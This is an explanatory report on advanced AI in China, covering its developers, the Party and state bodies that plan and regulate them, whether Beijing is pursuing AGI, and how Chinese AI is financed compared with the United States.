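# What shapes advanced AI in China, and whether the United States and China are racing

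## Who builds and governs AI in China, and what does it mean to call it a race?

China is the second centre of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), after the United States. About ten Chinese companies build large general-purpose models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Communist Party and government bodies at many levels plan, subsidise and regulate their work. American officials and executives often describe the two countries as racing, and people use that description to argue for policies such as restricting chip sales to China and resisting any slowdown of AI development in the United States. Judging whether the description is accurate requires knowing who the builders are, whom they answer to, and which of at least three meanings of "race" is intended.

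### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. People use these terms in quite different ways. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and a company founder who says they are pursuing AGI may mean something weaker or stronger than this definition.

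A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and that status does not last. According to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Training is a large one-off job. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* that China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, used 8,192 Huawei chips to train a model it released in early December 2026. Running a model then takes additional compute for each answer.

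Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Press reports usually call these models "open source". Someone who runs one on their own machines pays only for chips and electricity, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copy.

### The companies

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of Chinese industrial policy for AI, concluded that private firms drive Chinese AI more than state laboratories do, although public laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also build models. Tech Buzz China's *Forget the Leaderboard* (2026) followed ten active developers and found that they differ most clearly in whether they own their route to users or have to rent one.

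Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent build their AI models in-house. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group whose Qwen team builds the Qwen models. ByteDance runs the video app Douyin and the video editor CapCut, and its research division, Seed, builds the Doubao models. Tencent operates the messaging app WeChat and builds the Hunyuan models. These companies can offer their models to the hundreds of millions of people who already use their apps every day. For instance, a user can make a clip with ByteDance's video generator inside CapCut and post it to Douyin, and ByteDance learns from the usage data. The food-delivery platform Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi now build large models in-house too.

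DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax have no such audience. They must build one, win business customers one at a time, or sell through other companies' cloud services.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that the goal was still AGI, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It owns little of the hardware behind them and rents computing power for training, preferably from providers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models and came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax,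 Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings*. MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and its backers include Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on consecutive days in January 2026, and Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) described Z.ai as the first of the "AI tigers" to do so.

Chinese media and investors used the label "tigers" for six start-ups, which the newsletter Interconnects listed as Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two are already no longer at the frontier. Baichuan turned to healthcare, and Alibaba absorbed 01.AI's model and infrastructure teams.

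The survivors are privately run, but big platforms and state-backed institutions have stakes in some of them. Alibaba has invested in five of the laboratories that Tech Buzz China followed. Tencent was among the largest investors when DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan (US$15 billion) in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions also joined the round.

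Huawei, the telecommunications-equipment maker, matters to Chinese AI mainly because of its Ascend chips, a domestic alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. The research institute Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI developers and concluded that the developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring Chinese chips.

### The Party and the state

Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee hold the highest authority over AI in China. Below them, Party commissions under senior leaders set the direction for fields such as cyberspace and science. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, and the ministries and agencies beneath it write almost all the regulations. Sheehan maps this hierarchy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and stresses that the Party holds the real power even where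 a state body has the formal role. He also warns that outsiders cannot see the internal politics clearly and that parts of his map are informed speculation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public-facing AI services and runs the system for registering and testing models before release. It is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs that commission, which gives the CAC close access to the top leadership. The CAC's work on AI has mostly focused on political content, but in the last two years or so it has also paid attention to cyberattacks and other dangers.

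The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planner. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed Chinese leaders by showing how far behind their own companies were, and they apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats the order of signatures on regulations as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, and this order gives some evidence of the NDRC's role. The NDRC signed the July 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. It now also leads work on AI Plus, the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy and public services.

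The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and many of the technical standards, and it does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 national AI plan. Since 2023 it has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission, a role in which it advises leaders on where AI is heading more than it regulates it.

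The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in September 2026 warning that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. Chen also cited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make software weaknesses easier to find and exploit, the Associated Press reported.

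Several of these bodies often act jointly. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan for AI in factories, came from eight of them at once, including the CAC and the NDRC. Joint signatures do not settle who is responsible, however. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and holds authority across all the ministries concerned. (The same analysis finds a similar gap in Washington.)

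It is therefore rather imprecise to treat "China" as a single actor in AI policy. The CAC's interest in control and the NDRC's interest in growth favor different policies. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders tightened control from 2020, when they thought Chinese AI was strong, and loosened it after ChatGPT made them doubt this.

Provinces and cities also fund laboratories, set up pilot zones and turn signals from the central government into their own targets. Liaoning, in the industrial north-east, has announced that it wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Local officials can also control access to companies. In Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, the authorities reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's leaders, and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

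### Three things people call a race

AI companies compete for customers, and their prices differ widely. In July 2026 a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Much of this competition is among Chinese firms. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days, and *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) uses the word "race" for this domestic contest. A company can do well in this market with a model some way behind the best. The American delivery firm DoorDash uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" and is pleased with both the quality and the cost.

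States compete in AI for power, which includes economic strength, military capability and influence over other countries. Their means include subsidies, export controls and diplomacy. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A government can compete in this way without aiming at AGI. RAND observed in 2025 that people in Washington sometimes spoke of a "race to AGI", while the discussion in Beijing was less abstract and focused on industrial uses. By contrast, China Brief (2025) holds that Chinese leaders treat AGI itself as a lever of international power.

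"Race" can also mean a sprint to AGI or ASI, in which developers trade safety for speed. Each developer hurries, or cuts safety work, because it expects its rivals to do so. This pattern is called racing dynamics, and it can arise even if nobody involved wants the result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reasons similarly in an essay, arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since any longer delay would let Chinese projects that had not slowed down pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes and disputes the essay.

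Developers' beliefs about their rivals drive the sprint. American developers who think their Chinese counterparts are rushing towards ASI will hurry too, even if most of those counterparts are in fact selling cheap coding tools. The sprint also doesn't require two countries, since it could happen between two laboratories in California.

Evidence for one of these contests is therefore weak evidence for another. Moonshot's prices show that it wants customers, but they are very weak evidence about whether it skimps on safety testing. A president's remark about winning does not show that any laboratory in either country has changed its schedule because of it.

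### Describing and prescribing

Claims about the race can also be descriptive (about how things are) or prescriptive (about what someone ought to do). Measurements can support or undermine a descriptive claim, such as "The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones." A prescriptive claim, such as "The United States should keep its lead as large as possible," rests on facts, but also on a view of what matters and a forecast of what the policy would bring about.

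Qian's essay contains both the descriptive claim, which is Qian's own reading of the benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and the prescriptive one, which is Amodei's advice to democracies generally. A reader can accept the description without accepting the advice. One reader may see a gap of some months as a reason to widen it, and another as proof that there is already room to slow down. Benchmarks cannot settle how big a lead is big enough, and when Qian asked people in Washington, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

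### Timeline

- **July 2017.** The State Council publishes a national AI plan, with the goal of making China a global leader in the field by 2030.
- **October 2022.** The US government restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI launches ChatGPT the following month.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model comparable to the best American ones, and says that it trained its models on a very small budget.
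- **August 2025.** The State Council issues the AI Plus plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.
- **July 2026.** Moonshot releases Kimi K3, at that point the largest open-weight model anyone had published.
- **September 2026.** Trump and Xi hold a summit in Washington, four months after their meeting in Beijing led to plans for official talks on AI.

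## What do China's leaders want from AI, and are they aiming at AGI?

China's leaders have published goals for AI since 2017. Most of their numerical targets are for the size of the industry or how widely people and firms use AI. They also want China to depend less on foreign chips and software. AGI comes up in a few places, always briefly, and analysts disagree about how much to infer from these mentions.

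### The published goals

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the matching output targets for the core AI industry as more than 150 billion yuan, then 400 billion, then 1 trillion (about US$140 billion). Only these output targets can be checked, and the plan's objectives don't define "world-leading", so officials will have a good deal of room to declare success in 2030.

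The Chinese phrase now usually translated as AGI appears in the 2017 plan only in a box of research topics, at the end of an entry on big data. DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI". The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, and this ambiguity recurs throughout the dispute over China's aims. The drafters were still ambitious about what machines might do. Another of their research topics is hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The 2030 objectives call for major breakthroughs in hybrid intelligence but don't require a system at that level.

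In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's roughly two dozen most senior officials, that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition, and he urged scientists into uncharted territory. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, quotes the speech at length and acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI. The Politburo first used it in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which in early 2025 published an imagined debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. At another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, Xi urged a nationwide mobilisation, but for self-reliance, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*.

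The AI Plus plan of August 2025 is about adoption. The State Council wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Smart devices include AI-enabled phones and computers, so China could probably get most of the way to 90% with today's models and many new phones. The South China Morning Post judged that the plan stopped short of pursuing AGI, though its reporter saw longer-term ambitions in the emphasis on basic capabilities. The plan also doesn't mention competition or the United States, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* points out.

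A similar plan for AI in factories followed in January 2026. Its targets for 2027 are three to five general-purpose models in use across manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration scenarios. American Affairs treats these numbers more as signals of priority than as firm commitments, since local officials work out the details.

China's current five-year plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, refers to AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan. Most of these references concern uses such as crop breeding, power grids, tutoring and diagnosis in local clinics. AGI appears only in part of one sentence, which encourages work on AI agents, robots and a few other fields before adding "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

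Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* considers this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It suggests that officials may have chosen the cautious word "exploring" because they doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI, or because they don't want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds no near-term timeline in the wording. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that the 140-page plan spends less than half a sentence on AGI. Another argued that the line still matters because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the five-year plan, so it commits resources in a way that the 2017 document did not.

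### Useful AI or AGI?

Both sides of the dispute can quote official texts, partly because they use different standards. ChinaTalk counts people as committed to AGI if they expect AI to surpass humans at essentially every cognitive task within years and think this justifies very large investments now. Johnson requires only that AGI be among the goals of state planning. Chinese officials could easily meet Johnson's standard without meeting ChinaTalk's.

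RAND's survey of industrial policy and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* are both on the sceptical side. In Brookings' account, Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products such as cars and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because government policy steers them that way. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly finds that the five-year plan prioritises spreading AI through the economy over focusing exclusively on the frontier.

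The most useful evidence for this view is what officials did after the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023. ChinaTalk's Skeptic gives two examples. A couple of months after the meeting, the Party newspaper People's Daily ran an article that defined AGI as AI able to do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI, and said it was still at an early stage. MIIT then made AGI a focus of a funding round that also covered the metaverse, but the AGI projects it described were for data centres with just 1,024 chips by 2025, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry does not seem to have understood the Politburo's mention of AGI as an order to pursue human-level AI.

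The Believer replies that Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". This shows that a well-connected scientist takes the idea seriously, but not that Xi does. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that the arguments could soon be out of date.

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, March 2026) points out that the new five-year plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. This makes it harder to argue that the official term for AGI only ever means systems like today's chatbots. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", since leaders want AI to solve many more immediate problems, including a shrinking workforce.

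Johnson argues that the sceptics have set up a false choice, because the Party treats frontier research and wide deployment as two halves of one strategy, in which deployment brings growth and legitimacy and breakthroughs bring a capability that no foreign government can withhold. The local evidence for this is good. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it issued measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai published a list of AGI subfields in April 2025. The national plan, published five months after Johnson's paper, used nearly the same words as the Beijing measures, which counts in the paper's favour.

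Johnson's evidence about national policy before 2026 is much weaker. The paper cites the phrase in the 2017 plan as proof that AGI was already a research target, but later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. It describes the AI Plus targets for devices and agents as "applied AGI", although none of the AI Plus passages it quotes contains the term. It also treats a 2025 MIIT instruction about "general large models" as an instruction about AGI. If planners distinguish the two terms, as Qian observes, a ministry's interest in large models is weak evidence of its interest in AGI.

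In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report that state-funded institutes in the inland city of Wuhan are pursuing AGI through "embodiment", which means letting AI learn by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one. They think people who look for a Chinese copy of OpenAI are missing this work. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation are putting AI services into the city's companies. A Peking University group is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of simulated people, which officials could use to test policies and monitor crowds. The researchers involved hope the AI will become more general as it learns from this activity.

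In the documents that Hannas and colleagues cite, publicly funded institutes name AGI as their goal. The documents are weaker evidence of a national programme, because most come from the institutes themselves, the city or local media, all of which have reasons to make the work sound important. Hannas and colleagues also say that a research guide from China's national science foundation confirms state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote is a general request for realistic simulations and does not mention Wuhan.

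The scale is also small. Wuhan's AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops (a measure of computing speed) in September 2024. American Affairs equates 190,000 petaflops in another province with about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would make the Wuhan centre equivalent to roughly 100. The two petaflop figures may count different kinds of calculation, which could change the result several-fold, but the centre still wouldn't be a frontier cluster. Embodied learning might need less compute than large language models do, but nobody has shown that it leads to AGI.

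According to American Affairs, China's central government has not chosen between scaling up language models, developing embodied AI and spreading existing tools, and for now it supports all three. This reading fits the documents better than the strong claims on either side.

### What company leaders want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies are much more direct than the state about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." According to Qian, Liang said that DeepSeek was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text). Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" in early 2025. Wu defined AGI as AI that could perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and argued that it would create the world's largest industry because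 wages make up about half of world output. By September 2025, Wu was calling AGI a certainty and had changed the ultimate goal to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Brookings presents Liang and Wu as exceptions, which seems too narrow. ChinaTalk also quotes Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, who called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and the founders of Z.ai and MiniMax, who made similar statements. Other executives disagree. Robin Li of the search company Baidu said that the best current AI was far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, emphasises practical problems instead.

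It is hard to know how much of this talk is sincere. Z.ai's chief executive described the company's route to AGI in an interview just before its stock market listing, when sounding ambitious was good for the share price. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Shanghai bar called "AGI Bar", whose slogan jokes that it is all about bubbles. Alibaba has at least committed 380 billion yuan (about US$52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, but a company that only wanted to rent out computing power would need much of the same equipment.

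Executives' statements are also poor evidence of what the state thinks. Johnson cites Wu's remarks as a sign that the Party-state regards AGI as attainable and necessary, but Wu runs a private company. Liang did meet Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The resulting report promised wide application of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang went to argue for AGI, he did not succeed.

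Scientists may have influenced China's leaders more than executives have. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, thinks that an AGI would have to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. Qian finds that many leading Chinese researchers share this view, and that the technologies listed beside AGI in the five-year plan closely match those they recommend. Chip shortages probably make this view more attractive, because it implies that robots and factories matter more and raw compute matters less.

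Judging Chinese developers' intent by whether they mention AGI can miss work that leads towards it. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai had already reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American laboratories would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and many of them expect AGI to come that way. Neither Chinese organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement". By June 2026 South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. A developer can get closer to AGI by trying to sell a better coding tool, whatever its founder or the government thinks about AGI.

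### Chen Yixin's article

State security minister Chen's September 2026 article, which warned of "hostile forces", is the most prominent official text on China's aims from the second half of the year. Chen called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and a new field of rivalry between major powers, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. He cited the war between the United States and Iran as proof of AI's military value. He wanted China to control its own core technologies, including advanced chips, and did not propose slowing down.

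As this suggests, China is in a race in the sense of competing with other states, but that is not new. In 2017, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build a first-mover advantage. Chen's instructions on how to develop AI are also familiar. In Cowhig's (2026) translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls for mobilising resources nationwide and for self-reliance, and in the same sentence for "an application-oriented approach".

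Most of Chen's concern is with what AI could do to the Party. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes Chen as viewing AI's risks in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, agrees that the Party worries above all about its hold on the political process, and notes that Chen borrowed phrases from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Since Chen was repeating Xi's language, he was probably not announcing a change of aim. But he runs an intelligence service, so this is fairly weak evidence about what the economic planners now think of AGI.

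### Would a crash programme be visible?

The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. China's own example is "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. In both cases, the government gave a defined project priority for scarce people and materials and kept the work secret. Xi invokes the Chinese precedent in general terms, but ChinaTalk found no sign in early 2025 that he had applied it to AGI. It suggested that the signs of a real change would be both a radical centralisation of resources and a new tone in public statements.

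Centralised compute would be the most telling sign of a push for AGI, since Chinese developers most obviously lack a few very large clusters. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024. That would have been enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips went to many smaller sites, and a lot of them sat underused. Under the five-year plan, planners will study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and the central government is taking back control over where data centres go. DigiChina's *Forum* explains the second measure as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money on data centres that nobody needs. The feasibility studies are consistent with ordinary infrastructure policy, but a government would also carry them out before building something much bigger. If the state builds such a cluster and reserves it for one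 developer or a small group, the sceptics should change their minds.

It is harder to assess whether China has a secret project, because a well-hidden one would leave few traces. The leading companies still publish technical reports and release most of their models. Zhejiang officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. This suggests that officials see the company as a strategic asset, but they might do the same for any prized local firm. A secret project on the American scale would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of researchers, who would suddenly stop publishing. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing either the chips or the missing publications.

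China has no visible national AGI project with a name and a budget. An earlier "AI megaproject" of about US$300 million ended up funding dozens of small research projects. State-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek in October 2026, but they did so in a funding round with private companies such as Tencent, which falls far short of the state taking over the work.

The closest thing to a crash programme in the five-year plan is for hardware and other basic technologies. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in several fields, which Trivium China lists as integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, foundational software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on the list. But success with chips would remove the main obstacle to a large AGI project later, whether or not anyone in Beijing is planning one now.

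## Who pays for AI in China, and how well is the money spent?

Large technology companies pay for most AI development in China, using their own profits and, increasingly, bank loans and share sales. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan (US$139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. The total includes spending by the three big state-owned phone companies. Other state money goes mainly to chips, young companies and local projects, and Rhodium Group expects little of it to reach the laboratories that build frontier models.

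### Where the money comes from

Alibaba and Tencent have funded AI mostly from shopping, games and advertising, but these businesses no longer bring in enough to cover the spending. Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the money left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. According to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, and its free cash flow was minus 69 billion. Advance payments for computing power caused part of the negative cash flow, so that quarter may exaggerate the trend.

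AI earns back very little of its cost. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that Rhodium Group found all Chinese AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year. That is less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending and roughly a tenth of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic report. American companies are also short of cash, but they cover the shortfall with bonds. The five largest cloud companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026.

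Chinese companies depend more than American ones on bank loans and share sales, so a falling stock market hurts them more. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology companies, fell 43% between late July and late November 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, were trading at roughly a tenth of their peak prices. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models.

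Venture deals in Chinese AI also fell, from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10.5 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026). Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* attributes the decline to political tension with the United States, which drove foreign investors away, and Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology companies. State investors filled much of the gap, supplying 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024. Fundraising recovered sharply in early 2026. AI start-ups raised over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

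State banks lend to AI companies, but the loans designed for small companies are modest. Some banks now offer "token loans" of several million yuan each, based on how much computing the borrower uses, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Banks Launch Token Loans to Fund AI Firms* (2026). The policy banks, which lend for government purposes, provide larger sums. Caixin Global's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) reports that in September 2025 they were preparing a 500 billion yuan investment programme for AI and other sectors, with 100 billion reserved for private companies.

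Government guidance funds are state-backed investment funds that aim to steer private money into favoured industries. A government puts in the first money and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose the companies. The best known, the "Big Fund" for semiconductors, raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024. The national AI fund, which two ministries set up in January 2025, is much smaller at 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It backs early-stage companies in areas from data and computing to robots and self-driving cars. Even if it spent all its money in one year, that would be about 6% of what Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

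The advertised sizes of China's guidance funds often exceed the money they have raised or invested. The government launched a national venture capital fund in 2025 with 100 billion yuan. People often describe it as a trillion-yuan fund, but that is the amount officials hope to attract from regional and private investors over its lifetime. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) puts total commitments to guidance funds at more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025, with about half of this invested. It also cites a study of 1,849 funds, which found that only 26% had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investment.

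### How the spending compares with the United States

The most widely quoted comparison comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. It says private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures come from a company called Quid and include venture capital and private equity deals.

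Figures for private investment miss most of the funding for Chinese AI. They exclude government-backed funding, as Stanford HAI points out, and what companies like Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own models. Quid counted only $1.5 billion of private investment in Chinese generative AI in 2025, when Alibaba was already spending from its 380 billion yuan infrastructure plan. Some of the money counted as private probably came from the state, since state investors supply so much of the capital in Chinese venture funds.

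Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion it records for all private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025. But state money probably doesn't close the gap with the United States. The $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year, and nearly all of it predates the current boom in large models. Even if state funds now supplied $30 billion a year, which seems generous, the American total for 2025 would still be almost seven times the Chinese one.

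The 23 to 1 ratio also reflects a few very large American deals, such as OpenAI's $40 billion round. From 2013 to 2025, the ratio of private investment was about 6 to 1.

Data-centre spending is a better basis for comparison because it covers what companies spend, wherever they got the money. Rhodium Group compares its figure of $139 billion for China in 2026 with about $800 billion for the United States, also a ratio of about 6 to 1. The Chinese figure is uncertain because it's unclear exactly what it covers. Rhodium Group names ByteDance's larger budget as the biggest contributor to this year's increase, but leaves ByteDance off its list of the 13 companies it surveyed. Goldman Sachs had forecast a little over $70 billion for 2026, but only for the leading internet companies.

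The credit-rating agency Moody's found that facilities and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The gap in physical capacity between the United States and China may therefore be smaller than the gap in spending, though cheap construction doesn't make up for a lack of advanced chips.

### From a central target to a local project

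A local AI project usually starts when a central body names a favoured industry. Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China, found that provinces and cities then redirect their guidance funds to show that they are following Beijing, and that private investors follow their lead. For example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023. Local governments soon issued their own robot plans and set up funds, and within two years China had more than 150 humanoid robot manufacturers.

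Career incentives explain much of this behaviour. Officials typically change posts every three to five years, and they need results to show before their next review. A data centre is useful because it's large, visible and quick to build. A research programme that might produce results in ten years is much less attractive, especially if a successor would get the credit.

To attract companies, officials offer compute vouchers, which subsidize rented computing time for small companies and researchers. Regional governments also provide land, renewable power, tax breaks and faster approvals. They set up laboratories and pilot zones to speed up research and train people, according to RAND. Shenzhen has its own 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

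Cities then copy each other. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports that Chengdu began a voucher programme in 2023 and later promised 100 million yuan for research institutions. Shanghai put the same amount into a similar scheme for training language models, and Shandong province set aside 30 million yuan. Henan province and a development zone in Beijing published early plans.

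The money usually has to stay local. Many funds can invest only in their own province or city, and officials often require companies to bring business back to the area. Singer and Sheehan point out one advantage, that government funds reach inland areas that private investors avoid. But DiPippo and colleagues found that these local rules also send money to weak companies, because poorer provinces have few strong ones, and lead cities to fund the same kinds of factories.

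Guian New Area, a development zone beside the city of Guiyang in Guizhou province, is an example of how this works for data centres. In 2021 the central government named its strategy of putting data centres in the less crowded west "Eastern Data, Western Computing". It also told data centres to get 80% of their power from renewable sources by 2030. Guizhou has a cool climate, empty land and plenty of renewable energy, so it suited both policies. Companies have built dozens of data centres in the province, including Huawei's largest, which is in Guian.

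In The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, residents say the area has gained roads, jobs and two universities. They had reason to be careful about criticising a central policy, but the roads and universities are real benefits. The wider evidence is less encouraging. Guizhou's economy grew by 7.4% a year over the past decade, but wages grew more slowly there than in all but one other province. Andrew Stokols, a researcher at Singapore Management University, doubts that data centres create many local jobs beyond their own. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) adds that local debt is high.

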